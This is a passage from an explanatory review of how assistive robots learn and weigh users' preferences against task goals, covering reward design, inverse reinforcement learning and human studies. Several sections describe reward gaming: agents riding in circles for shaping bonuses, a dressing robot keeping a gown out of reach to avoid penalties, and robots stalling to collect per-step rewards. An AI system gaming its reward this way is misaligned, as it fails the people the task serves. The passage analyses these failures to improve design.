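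In the bathing task, the success rate rose from 15% with the goal reward alone to 60% with the full method. In the drinking task it rose from 90% to 100%, and the penalty for spills fell from 53 to 16.5.

### How much of the gain comes from the inference?

In the feeding table, the robot that had to infer the user's preferences did better than the one trained on the user's true reward. The forecasts, which only the first robot had, are the more likely cause, because it couldn't have known the preferences better than the second. A further test supports this explanation. With the forecasts but without the inferred preferences, the user's reward was 118.2, so inferring the preferences added only 0.4.

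That difference is too small to mean much. In another feeding test, Qin and colleagues varied how the robot blended old and new estimates, and the user's reward ranged from 108.1 to 113.7 among the versions that blended them. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

The separate penalties show the effect of the inference more clearly than the total does. With the inference, the penalty for spills fell from 2.9 to 0.7 and the penalty for excessive force fell from 4.6 to 0.3. If the penalties count towards the total exactly as printed, the inference improved the preference part of the reward by about 6.8, while the goal part fell by about 6.3. On this reading, the robot learned to be gentler but gave up some goal reward.

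Qin and colleagues report two different penalties for excessive force for the robot trained on the goal alone. The penalty is −4.6 in the main results and −18.6 in the test that removes parts of the method, although every other figure for that robot is the same. The second number is almost exactly four times the first, and there were four types of user, so one table probably gives an average and the other a sum. If −4.6 is right, the forecasts did nothing to reduce excessive force and all of the improvement came from the inference, but if −18.6 is right, most of the improvement came from the forecasts.

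The bathing result is more impressive but harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues did not test the forecasts alone in that task or report a robot trained on the user's true reward, so the improvement might have little to do with preferences. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test episodes. An increase from 3 successes to 12 would be unlikely to come from chance in the test episodes alone, but another training run could give a different result. The best bathing robot in *Assistive Gym*, which trained on the true shared reward with a helpful person, succeeded 81% of the time. The comparison is rough because that was a different robot and the best of three training runs.

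All the users were simulated, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Each was a policy that learned alongside the robot, which took about 12 hours of computing for the feeding task. Such a user pursues its reward more consistently than a person would, and it adapts to this particular robot. The robot also infers the user's preferences while it is still learning the task. A real person could not provide as much practice as this training requires, and would not want to be fed by a robot that is still learning how hard to press. The experiments don't show whether a robot that already knows how to feed people could infer a new person's preferences during a meal.

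### What studies with real people have tested

Several recent dressing studies measured how comfortable people were without learning what each person preferred. For *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), an occupational therapist used a force-measuring device to pull a sleeve onto the arms of seven healthy volunteers, who held postures that imitated the muscle stiffness common after a stroke. The researchers used the measurements to help decide when the robot should suspect a snag or excessive force. Measured limits are sounder than guesses, but these reflect what one therapist did with seven people.

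*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) reports a study in which people moved their arms while a robot dressed them, then rated whether the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), participants rated comfort and how freely they could move. That paper's new method did better than all the alternatives on comfort, dressing progress and handling movement. Because the method responds to how a person moves, it can make dressing more pleasant for most people even without data on their individual preferences.

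*GRACE* (2025) personalises the robot's behaviour to what a person can do. It predicts how far they can reach and hands them objects within that range. In a study with a real robot, it improved participants' success, safety and sense of control and reduced their physical effort, but the participants were only emulating limited movement. A person's comfortable range also differs from their preference, since someone who can reach an object may still want the robot to bring it closer.

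A more basic difficulty in bathing is that the robot may not be able to measure the relevant features. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) recorded clinicians as they washed people with mild and strong pressure. The mild pressure was often too low to distinguish from noise, and in several cases it fell below the sensor's minimum of 0.04 newtons. A robot with similar sensors could not learn that someone prefers one gentle touch to another. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressure came from the hand that steadied the body, not the one that wiped. A preference reward that penalised all force might therefore teach a robot to stop supporting a person who had complained only about the scrubbing.

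Studies with people who need assistance have mostly let them state their preferences in words. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested a robot with ten adults who had severe physical impairments. The learned preferences were how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the person, and how far away it should stay. But the researchers deliberately left out feeding and handovers, and a person controlled the arm remotely, so the study covers preferences about a nearby robot but not about its touch.

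Feeding robots have gone further outside the laboratory. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a system that lets people say or type what they want and uses a language model to change the robot's sequence of actions. Its developers consulted 21 people with disabilities and tested it for five days in the homes of two community researchers. Because the person changes the robot's behaviour directly, the robot doesn't have to infer preference weights. Direct control may also be an advantage in itself, because, as *Improving through Interaction* points out, people can feel that a fully autonomous assistant takes away some of their control.

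The closest real-world counterpart to a learned preference about touch comes from Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*. Their robot washes a person in bed and may touch them with several parts of its arm at once. It keeps an estimate of the greatest comfortable force for each part of the body, $f^{\max}(b)$, and tries to keep the excess at zero:

$$J_b=\max\big(0,\;f(b)-f^{\max}(b)\big)$$

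If the robot presses on the abdomen with 7 newtons and the limit is 5, the excess is 2 newtons. A remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" slightly lowers that limit.

Reducing the force in one place may increase it in another, so the robot also learns which parts of the body to prioritize. The controller deals with the most important objective first, then uses whatever freedom of movement is left for the next one. Wiping along the planned path is also one of these objectives. After a complaint, the robot moves its arm away, tries different priority orders in a simulated copy of the situation, and resumes with the one it has learned. This spares the person most of the trial and error if the simulation predicts the forces well.

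The robot starts from cautious limits based on a study of many people's preferences. Madan and colleagues argue that these limits can't replace feedback during the task, because people may feel differently about their stated preferences once the robot touches them. They tested *PrioriTouch* with people in a realistic caregiving task and report that it adapted to individual preferences without reducing task performance or comfort. The method still depends on the person to report discomfort. Someone who lies in bed all day, or who has little sensation in one arm, may have limits far from the starting values and may not be able to report discomfort in time.

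Comfort also changes with posture, clothing and tiredness, so a limit that was right at the start of a bath may be wrong by the end. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studied a related problem in the scratching task from *Assistive Gym*, with an itch that moves along the person's arm. The robot can't see the itch, so it learns to estimate where it is and when it moves. It earned about twice as much reward as the next best method (231 compared with 115, averaged over three training runs). A robot could in principle track a changing force limit in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that, because the simulated person changes where they want to be scratched, not how firmly.

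## How much should the preference count against the goal?

In most of the experiments on touch, the designers decided in advance how much a gentler touch was worth compared with progress on the task. In the shared reward, the trade-off weight $\lambda$ represents that decision. The team will give up at most $\lambda$ units of goal reward for one unit of preference reward. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a weight of 1 on "cheese first", the robot will pass cheese worth 0.6 to the goal ahead of sauce worth 1, because the cheese's total is $0.6+0.5=1.1$. If the cheese is worth 0.4 to the goal, its total is 0.9 and the robot passes the sauce first.

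Candon and colleagues call $\lambda$ domain-specific, but a robot that is free to learn any $w$ can cancel out the designer's choice by learning larger or smaller weights. The choice of $\lambda$ matters when something else limits the size of the weights. If the software keeps every weight between −1 and 1, for instance, $\lambda=0.5$ means that no single feature can justify giving up more than 0.5 of goal reward, however strongly the person feels about it.

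### What a person's choices reveal

Under the Boltzmann model, the odds that a person chooses action $a$ over action $b$ depend on two differences, one in goal reward and one in features:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(b\mid s)}=\beta\big[\Delta R^{\text{goal}}+\lambda\,w\cdot\Delta\phi\big]$$

When both actions serve the goal equally well, $\Delta R^{\text{goal}}$ is 0 and the choice depends only on the product $\beta\lambda w$. This product is 1 both for a fairly careful person with a mild preference for cheese first ($\beta=2$, $\lambda w=0.5$) and for a less careful person with a stronger preference ($\beta=1$, $\lambda w=1$), so both add the cheese first with probability 0.73. The robot cannot tell these two people apart from such choices, however many it observes.

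This does no harm as long as cheese and sauce stay equally useful, because the robot should pass the cheese first to either person. But suppose the cheese is at the back of the fridge, and fetching it has a goal value of 0.4, compared with 1 for the sauce. For the careful person, the totals are 0.9 for cheese and 1 for sauce, so the robot should pass the sauce. For the less careful person, they are 1.4 and 1, so it should pass the cheese. Data from cases where the goal and the preference don't conflict therefore can't show what the robot should do when they do. Passing the sauce to the less careful person would lose 0.4 of shared reward, compared with 0.1 for passing the cheese to the careful person.

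To tell the two apart, the robot needs to see choices in which the actions differ in goal value.

| The person's choice | Careful, mild preference ($\beta=2$, $\lambda w=0.5$) | Less careful, strong preference ($\beta=1$, $\lambda w=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese over sauce, equally useful | 73% | 73% |
| Cheese worth 0.4 over sauce worth 1 | 45% | 60% |
| Cheese worth 0 over sauce worth 1 | 27% | 50% |
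| A topping worth 1 over one worth 0, with no preference between them | 88% | 73% |

The last row involves no preference at all, but it reveals $\beta$, which the robot needs to judge how strong the preference is. If $L_{\text{tie}}$ is the log-odds of choosing cheese in a tie, and $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the log-odds of choosing the more useful action when only the goal is at stake, then

$$\lambda w=\Delta R^{\text{goal}}\,\frac{L_{\text{tie}}}{L_{\text{goal}}}$$

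where $\Delta R^{\text{goal}}$ is the difference in goal value in the second kind of choice. A person who picks cheese 73% of the time has a $L_{\text{tie}}$ of 1. If they pick the useful topping 88% of the time when the difference is 1, $L_{\text{goal}}$ is 2 and $\lambda w$ is 0.5. If they pick it only 73% of the time, $\lambda w$ is 1.

These differences in probability are small, so the robot needs many choices. If the person is the careful one and the robot starts out undecided, it will need, on average, about 65 choices like those in the second row to reach odds of 19 to 1. It would need about 27 like those in the third row, or about 44 like those in the last. Three pizzas with five toppings each involve only 15 additions, and many of those are ties.

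Button presses could be much more efficient here. Suppose the person approves only the best available action, as the simulated person did. If they approve when the robot passes the sauce while the cheese is worth 0.4, $\lambda w$ is at most 0.6, so that one press rules out the strong preference. Real presses are less reliable, but a press during a conflict is still far more informative about $\lambda w$ than a press during a tie.

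Candon and colleagues partly addressed the problem by fitting $\beta$ on the practice pizza. Participants followed a basic preference for that pizza, so if the researchers knew its weights, $\beta$ was the only unknown. The method assumes that people follow a practice preference as carefully as one they chose themselves. It also doesn't measure how strong the chosen preference was. Someone who picks "cheese first" from a list has not said how long they would wait for the cheese, so the "true" weight used to check the estimate presumably reflects the designers' scale as much as the person's feelings.

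### What more data can settle

If people plan ahead, which the pizza model doesn't allow for, their behaviour leaves more open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of a noisy planner whose choices an observer knows perfectly. In the notation used here, they are all the rewards of the form

$$R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

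where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of each action, $s'$ is the next state, and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward that explains the behaviour equally well. With 100 states and five actions in each, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, and 100 remain free.

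A planner may choose an action for the immediate reward or for what the action leads to. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Likewise, the person who returns the mushrooms to make room for the cheese could seem to dislike clutter.

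More observations of the same kind do not help, but observations under different conditions can. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the related case where several experts share a reward but face different conditions. The pizza robot could therefore learn more from watching the same person in a kitchen with a different layout than from watching them make another ten pizzas in the same kitchen.

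The other way to narrow the possibilities is to assume something about the reward. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards that rarely change over time or that depend on only a few features. The pizza robot's known goal and features narrow the possibilities much further. Without such knowledge, a researcher can pick one of the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule and analyses how accurately finite data can recover the chosen reward. The method then has a single reward to estimate, but the person's actual reward may be a different one.

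Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what different kinds of data can determine about a reward, given an unlimited amount. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves even more undetermined than noisy behaviour, because a person who never slips will add the cheese first every time, whether $\lambda w$ is 0.01 or 10. If the person sometimes slips, the frequency of the slips indicates how strong the preference is. That estimate depends on an accurate noise model, however, and Skalse and colleagues point out that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

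Much of this ambiguity is harmless when a robot learns its whole reward from behaviour, because an error in scale multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. But when the designer fixes the scale of the goal reward and the robot learns the preference, an error in $\beta$ rescales only the preference and so changes how much it counts against the goal.

### When small rewards add up

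So far, $\lambda$ has set how much one unit of preference counts against one unit of goal reward in a single step. A robot that plans ahead compares totals over the whole task, where the balance between preference and goal reward can be very different.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for finishing a job and a preference bonus of 0.3 for every step in which it works the way the person likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is worth $0.3/(1-0.99)=30$ if the robot never finishes. If it finishes after $T$ steps, and finishing ends the bonus, the total is

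$$30\,(1-0.99^T)+10\times0.99^T=30-20\times0.99^T$$

The total discounted reward is 13.6 for 20 steps and 22.7 for 100. Each delay increases the total, so the best plan is to keep collecting the bonus and never finish. The robot should finish as soon as it can if the bonus is below 0.1 per step and never finish if it is above 0.1, so no moderate bonus produces a short delay. The threshold also depends on the discount factor, which designers may regard as a technical setting. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless bonus of 0.3 per step is worth only 3, so the robot finishes.

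Penalties have the opposite effect and can make doing nothing the better option. If the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 per working step because the person dislikes being touched, a 60-step job adds up to a penalty of 12 without discounting. Finishing earns 10, so the total is −2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A faster robot that needs only 40 steps would receive a penalty of 8, leaving a total of 2, so it would do the job. The dressing robot that held the gown just out of the person's reach similarly avoided penalties by not finishing the task.

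Discounting can also shift the balance, even when the robot collects the preference reward only once. At a discount factor of 0.99, a finishing reward of 10 that is 60 steps away is worth about 5.5 now, while a preference reward in the current step counts in full. The robot will therefore give up almost twice as much of the finishing reward to get the preference reward as it would if the designer's $\lambda$ alone set the trade-off.

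Rewards added to help a robot learn can cause the same problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle-riding agent that gets extra reward for keeping its balance. The accumulated reward can exceed the reward for reaching the destination, so the agent may ride in circles if turning towards the destination is risky. A soccer robot with a bonus for touching the ball can neglect to score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went round in circles instead of completing the course. A preference reward given at every step adds up in the same way, although none of the extra rewards in these examples represented a person's preference about how to do the task.

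In the bathing task in *Assistax*, the episode ends as soon as the robot has washed every target point on the arm, which also ends the preference reward. A robot could in principle get more total reward by leaving the last point unwashed, depending on the size of the bonus for washing it.

The simplest remedy is to reward an event once instead of rewarding a condition in every step. "Cheese first" is already an event, so a robot can't get more reward by taking longer over it. For speed or force, the designer can score the whole job and give the preference reward only on completion. If a well-liked job adds 3 to the 10 for finishing, the robot gets 13 for doing it well and nothing for stalling. If the deduction for a disliked job can never exceed 4, the robot always gets at least 6 for finishing, so doing nothing is no longer the better option.

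Both remedies have drawbacks. A robot learns little about which movement the person liked from a reward given only at the end. An average over the job barely reflects brief events, since one hard push with a penalty of 5 lowers the average over 60 steps by only 0.08. And sometimes a reward should accumulate, because a minute of uncomfortable pressure is worse than a second of it. In that case, the designer has to make sure that the total penalty over the longest job the robot might do stays below the value of finishing.

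### Guiding the robot without changing what is best

Designers can also add rewards that never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this with potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number, $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

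When the robot adds up these rewards over a task of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 when the task ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Every route therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route doesn't change. If the soccer robot's potential were higher when it has the ball, it would gain reward for getting the ball and lose that reward for giving it up, so it couldn't increase its total reward by repeating the cycle.

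Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may change the best policy. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

Potential-based shaping suits the goal reward, where a designer wants to guide the robot towards a finished pizza without rewarding detours. It doesn't suit a preference reward, which is supposed to change the best policy. Suppose a designer expresses "cheese first" by giving a potential of 1 to a pizza with only cheese on it and 0 to every other state. Adding the cheese first gives a reward of $\gamma$. Adding the sauce next takes the pizza out of that state and gives a reward of $-1$, which is worth $-\gamma$ after discounting. The total is 0, the same as for sauce first. The preference therefore has no effect on what a robot that plans ahead should do, however large $\lambda$ is. An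 ordinary preference reward gives 1 for adding the cheese first and subtracts nothing later.

A designer might not notice the mistake at first. A robot that looks only one step ahead, as the pizza model assumes, would count the gain but not the later loss, so it would pass the cheese first as intended. The preference would stop affecting the robot's behavior only when someone gave it a planner that looks further ahead.

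A preference added through potential-based shaping could also appear to work early in training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial Q-values (its first guesses about future reward). Shaping thus gives the learner a head start, and the preference's effect would fade as the robot learned the task.

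The humanoid robot experiments in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* fit this account. Potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but they were easier to tune because their scale mattered much less than that of ordinary shaping rewards. This is an advantage when the reward only guides the robot towards a goal, but if the size of a preference reward made no difference, the robot would be ignoring the person's preference.

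The free function $v$ in Cao and colleagues' result has the same form as a potential, apart from its sign. A reward that doesn't change a planner's behaviour can't be inferred from that behaviour.

### Ways to set the weight

Setting $\lambda$ by hand is quick and needs no data from the user. The Brown slides call balancing the scales of different rewards "tricky in practice", but judging concrete cases is easier than choosing a number. If the designer thinks the robot should fetch the cheese first when this lowers the goal reward by 0.2, but not when it lowers it by 0.6, then $\lambda w$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. A few such cases may narrow the range enough. The designer has to check them again if the task gets longer, the robot gets faster or the discount factor changes. Using one value for everybody also treats mild and strong preferences the same.

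A fixed budget, as in *Assistax*, limits the preference reward to a set share of the maximum reward per step. If the goal reward is at most 1 per step and the preference gets 40% of the combined maximum, the preference reward is at most 0.67. The robot will never give up more than 0.67 of goal reward in that step to satisfy the preference, however many features the designer adds. But because the weights only divide up the budget, they show only the preferences' relative importance. Someone who cares a little about speed and force gets the same reward as someone who cares intensely about both. The budget also applies to each step, so the preference reward can still add up to more than a single reward for finishing the task.

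Learning $\lambda w$ from observed trade-offs can capture these differences between people. The robot needs to see choices in which the goal and the preference conflict, and these may be rare if everything is within easy reach. It could create some by placing the cheese a little further away and watching whether the person reaches for it, but this would make the work harder. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each resolves something the other doesn't. They also found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same. This is a reason to vary the situations rather than add types of feedback in the same situation.

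Skalse and colleagues proved that, if rewards can depend on which state an action happens to lead to, data from one environment may provide almost no information about the reward wherever the dynamics differ. The pizza reward depends only on the current state and action, so this result doesn't apply in its strongest form. But the person and the robot may still estimate an action's drawbacks differently. If someone doesn't realise how long the arm takes to reach the back of the fridge, their approval of reaching there doesn't mean they would accept the delay.

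Asking the user avoids most of this inference. People don't think in units of goal reward, so the question has to use something familiar, such as time. If each second of delay reduces the goal reward by 0.01, the robot can ask, "Would you wait a minute to have the cheese first?" The careful person with $\lambda w=0.5$ would say no, because waiting a minute would reduce the goal reward by 0.6, and the person with $\lambda w=1$ would say yes. If $\lambda w$ could be anywhere between 0 and 2, five such questions, each halving the range, would narrow it to a range about 0.06 wide, if the answers are accurate.

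A question such as "Do you like the cheese first?" reveals only the direction of the preference, not its strength. According to Skalse and colleagues, even a complete set of error-free comparisons can't determine the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes none of the answers. The known goal reward can supply the scale, but only if the question asks the person to weigh the preference against the goal. Questions about gambles reveal more about relative strengths, but few people making a pizza will want to compare a certain short wait with a 30% chance of a long one.

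People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. A person may agree to wait a minute and then become impatient after 20 seconds, or may have more time today than tomorrow. For the pizza robot, a sensible compromise would be to set a modest starting value by hand, ask one question when the first real conflict arises, and then adjust the value based on what the person does. Candon and colleagues did not compare different values of $\lambda$, so it is still unknown how much this approach would improve the collaboration.

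## What should the robot do when preference and goal conflict?

Candon and colleagues assume that the preference never conflicts with the goal in their pizza model, so this question doesn't arise there. But a preference can interfere with a task in three ways. It may only slow the task down. If someone wants one ingredient on the workspace at a time, the robot helps make the same pizza, but it takes a few minutes longer. It may lower the quality of the result, as when a person asks for such a light touch that the washcloth leaves soap behind. Or it may prevent the robot from finishing, since a robot can't dress a person who wants no contact.

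A weighted sum of the goal and preference rewards treats equal losses of goal reward alike. If a delay and a missing ingredient each reduce the goal reward by 2 units, the robot will accept either one for the same gain in preference reward, although many people would mind the delay much less. The designer can raise the penalty for the missing ingredient, or use a rule that doesn't add the two rewards together.

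### Three plans and five rules

Suppose the robot can choose between three plans. $G$ is the total goal reward a plan earns and $P$ is its total preference reward.

| Plan | $G$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: make the full pizza and ignore the person's wishes | 10 | 0 |
| B: follow every wish and never finish | 0 | 10 |
| C: make a plainer pizza and follow some of the wishes | 4 | 4 |

No weighted sum will make the robot choose plan C, even though it looks like a natural compromise. The totals are 10 for A, $10\lambda$ for B and $4+4\lambda$ for C. Plan C beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and it beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 0.67. The robot therefore picks A when $\lambda$ is below 1 and B when it is above 1. When $\lambda$ is near 1, a small error in the learned weights can determine whether the pizza gets finished.

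On a graph of $G$ against $P$, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a plan that lies below a line joining two other available plans. If C scored (6, 6), it would be selected for any $\lambda$ between 0.67 and 1.5.

A good average over many evenings doesn't help someone who wants dinner tonight. That weakens one argument for rejecting C, which is that a robot alternating between A and B would average 5 on both scores and so do better than C.

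Other rules can choose C. In the table below, $G^*$ is the highest goal reward that any plan can earn.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximise $G+\lambda P$ | A if $\lambda<1$, B if $\lambda>1$ |
| Goal first, preference breaks ties | maximise $P$ among plans with $G=G^*$ | A |
| Goal first, with slack $\delta$ | maximise $P$ among plans with $G\ge G^*-\delta$ | C if $\delta$ is at least 6 but below 10 |
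| Minimum goal reward $g$ | maximise $P$ among plans with $G\ge g$ | C if $g$ is above 0 and at most 4 |
| Preference as a hard limit $p$ | maximise $G$ among plans with $P\ge p$ | C if $p$ is above 0 and at most 4 |

Using the preference only to break ties is called a lexicographic rule, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The rule never reduces the goal reward, but it can make the preference almost irrelevant. The robot would still choose A over a plan that satisfied every wish and had a goal reward of 9.99. The rule would work well for choosing the order of pizza toppings, where ties are common because the needed ingredients are all worth the same.

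A weighted sum with a small enough $\lambda$ has the same effect. Suppose there are eight features between 0 and 1, with weights between −1 and 1. The preference rewards of two actions can then differ by up to 8, so $\lambda$ has to be below 0.125 to guarantee that the robot chooses an action whose goal reward is higher by 1. Candon and colleagues want failing to advance the task to count as worse than violating a preference, but their formula guarantees this only if the designer keeps $\lambda$ that low.

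Slack gives the preference more influence, but the robot may use all of it for a tiny gain in preference. With a slack of 6, it would choose a plan scored (4, 0.1) over A, giving up most of the pizza for a benefit the person would hardly notice. The losses also add up if the robot applies the slack at every step. If it gives up at most 0.1 of future goal reward per step, it can lose up to $0.1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.99$. To keep the total loss to at most 1, the slack per step can be no more than 0.01.

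A minimum goal reward is easier to explain to a user because it can represent something concrete, such as a pizza with all its toppings. Narcomey and colleagues' planner does something similar by considering only plans that complete the task. Unlike slack, a fixed minimum doesn't adjust to the best score available. If the shop has run out of cheese and the best plan scores 2, no plan can reach a minimum of 3. If the best plan scores 20, the same minimum lets the robot give up 17 points of goal reward.

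The usual mathematical version of this rule is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the minimum applies to the expected reward. If the robot may choose at random, C is then no longer the best choice. The robot can pick A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, which gives an expected goal reward of exactly 3 and an expected preference reward of 7, compared with 4 for C. This meets the minimum, but there is no pizza on seven evenings out of ten. To get plan C, the designer has to require every plan the robot might choose to meet the minimum by itself.

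Treating the preference as a hard limit puts protecting the person ahead of completing the task. The robot chooses C with a limit of 4, but with a limit of 5 only B is left and the pizza never gets made, so a small error in the estimated limit can make the whole task fail. A hard limit is still right when crossing it would hurt someone. For force, the limit has to apply at every moment, because one hard push can injure a person however gentle the rest of the bath was. If no plan meets the limit, the robot should say so and stop.

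Designers can combine these rules. A bathing robot could treat painful force as a hard limit, require a minimum standard of cleanliness, and use a weighted sum to choose among the remaining plans. In the example, a cleanliness minimum of 3 rules out B, and the weighted sum then selects C if $\lambda$ is above 1.5. The weighted sum also prevents the waste that slack allows. At $\lambda=2$, the plan scored (4, 0.1) has a total of 4.2, which is lower than A's.

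### Putting the task first during training

A robot that learns by trial and error can face this conflict long before it has a good plan. The easiest way to avoid hurting someone is to stay away from them, as the dressing robot did when it held the gown out of reach. Some training methods therefore let the robot learn the task first.

In the assistive robot Qin and colleagues describe, the estimated preference reward counts only once the robot succeeds often enough, and its weight then depends on the latest success rate. Qin and colleagues don't give the threshold or the formula for the weight. In the three-plan example, this scheme would rule out B, because a robot that never finishes has a success rate of 0, so its preference reward would stop counting. But the robot would still choose A over C, because with the preference reward at full weight it maximises an ordinary sum, which is 10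 for A and 8 for C.

An abrupt gate could also make training unstable. Suppose it opens at a success rate of 80%. A robot that reaches 85% starts to follow the preference, becomes gentler and slower, and its success rate drops to 75%. The gate closes, the robot returns to its earlier behavior, and the cycle repeats. A preference weight that rises gradually with the success rate should make this less likely.

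Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, reduce the weight of the task instead. They start from the observation that designers know roughly how a robot should shake hands, but not how firmly a particular person wants it to grip. Their robot trains on a rough task reward plus a reward learned from a person's comparisons between pairs of attempts:

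$$r_{\text{train}}=k_t\,r_{\text{task}}+\hat r,\qquad k_t=k_0\,\frac{T-t}{T}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the last one. The task has weight $k_t$ and the preference has weight $\lambda$. With $k_0=15$, the task weight falls from 15 at the start to 7.5 halfway through, 1.5 after 90% of training and 0 at the end.

The experiments used the simulated feeding task from *Assistive Gym*. The rough task reward was the negative of the distance between the spoon and the mouth. A scripted teacher answered 50,000 questions about which of two complete feeding attempts was better. Three neural networks learned rewards from the answers, and the robot asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Liu and Chen added the task reward to two existing algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, and ran each version three times.

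Both versions did almost as well as robots trained on the true reward, and better than the original algorithms, which had to learn everything from comparisons. The distance reward was of little use by itself, which suggests it mainly helped the robot get the spoon near the mouth early in training, so the teacher had more useful attempts to compare. The method also worked with imperfect teachers, including one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and one who paid more attention to the end of each attempt.

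How quickly the task weight fell mattered. Besides the linear schedule, Liu and Chen tried two exponential ones. The faster one halved the weight about every 70,000 steps, in training that lasted 8 or 16 million steps, so the task reward had almost disappeared before the robot could learn much from it. They advise keeping the task reward active for a long time, though they still had to tune the starting weight carefully.

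The method Liu and Chen call reward shaping isn't potential-based, so the task reward could change which behaviour is best unless it fades out.

By the end of training, the robot maximises only the learned reward, so it keeps feeding the person only if that reward includes the task. In these experiments it did, because the scripted teacher compared attempts by their total reward, which included whether the food reached the mouth. A teacher who judged only gentleness would have produced a reward that favoured holding the spoon still. The separate preference score in the results, as Liu and Chen define it, also includes terms for distance and successful feeding. The study therefore shows that a rough task reward speeds up learning, but not that the method can resolve a conflict between goal and preference.

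This is also far more comparisons than a person could provide. At ten seconds each, 50,000 would take 139 hours. Qin and colleagues cite this work and say the reliance on explicit questions is one reason to infer preferences from interaction instead.

### Should the robot try to change the person's mind?

So far, we have assumed that the person's preference is fixed and the robot has to plan around it. But people sometimes prefer a worse method only because they don't know about a better one.

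*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The work goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forwards. A person who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way. If the robot always complies, the team uses the worse method, but if it always insists, the person may stop trusting it or refuse to use it.

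The robot can estimate how willing the person is to adapt. One model assumes that people remember only the last few steps. When the robot follows a different strategy from theirs, they switch to the robot's strategy with probability $\alpha$, called their adaptability. Someone with $\alpha=0$ never switches, and someone with $\alpha=1$ switches immediately. The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ at first, so it treats $\alpha$ as a hidden part of the state and plans its actions to maximise the team's expected reward.

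Suppose that facing the door is worth 10 and the person's preferred way is worth 6. Each time the robot and the person disagree, the table doesn't move and they lose 1. If the robot insists once more before giving in, it risks that loss for a chance $\alpha$ that the person switches, which would gain 4, so insisting is worthwhile when $\alpha$ is above 0.25. If all values of $\alpha$ are equally likely at the start, the expected chance of a switch is 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one refusal and 1/4 after two. The robot should therefore insist twice and then give way. In one published simulation, the robot also gives way after two steps with a person who never adapts.

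In an online experiment, 69 people watched videos of the table task and chose what to do. They were significantly more likely to switch to the better strategy with this robot than with one that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. They rated its performance as no worse, and trusted it more than a robot that always insisted on the better strategy.

A second experiment, with 43 people, tested whether those who refused to adapt would come to trust the robot over repeated tasks and then become more willing to adapt. The results did not support this. In a third experiment, with 58 people, participants who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing the robot in a hallway. Adaptability therefore seems to be at least partly a stable trait, so a robot could use what it learns about a person in one task to decide how long to insist in another.

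Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to a setting in which only the robot's actions change the world and the person's goal is partly hidden. Their robot improved team performance compared with one that strictly followed people's preferences, and it kept trust high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports the same pattern for social navigation.

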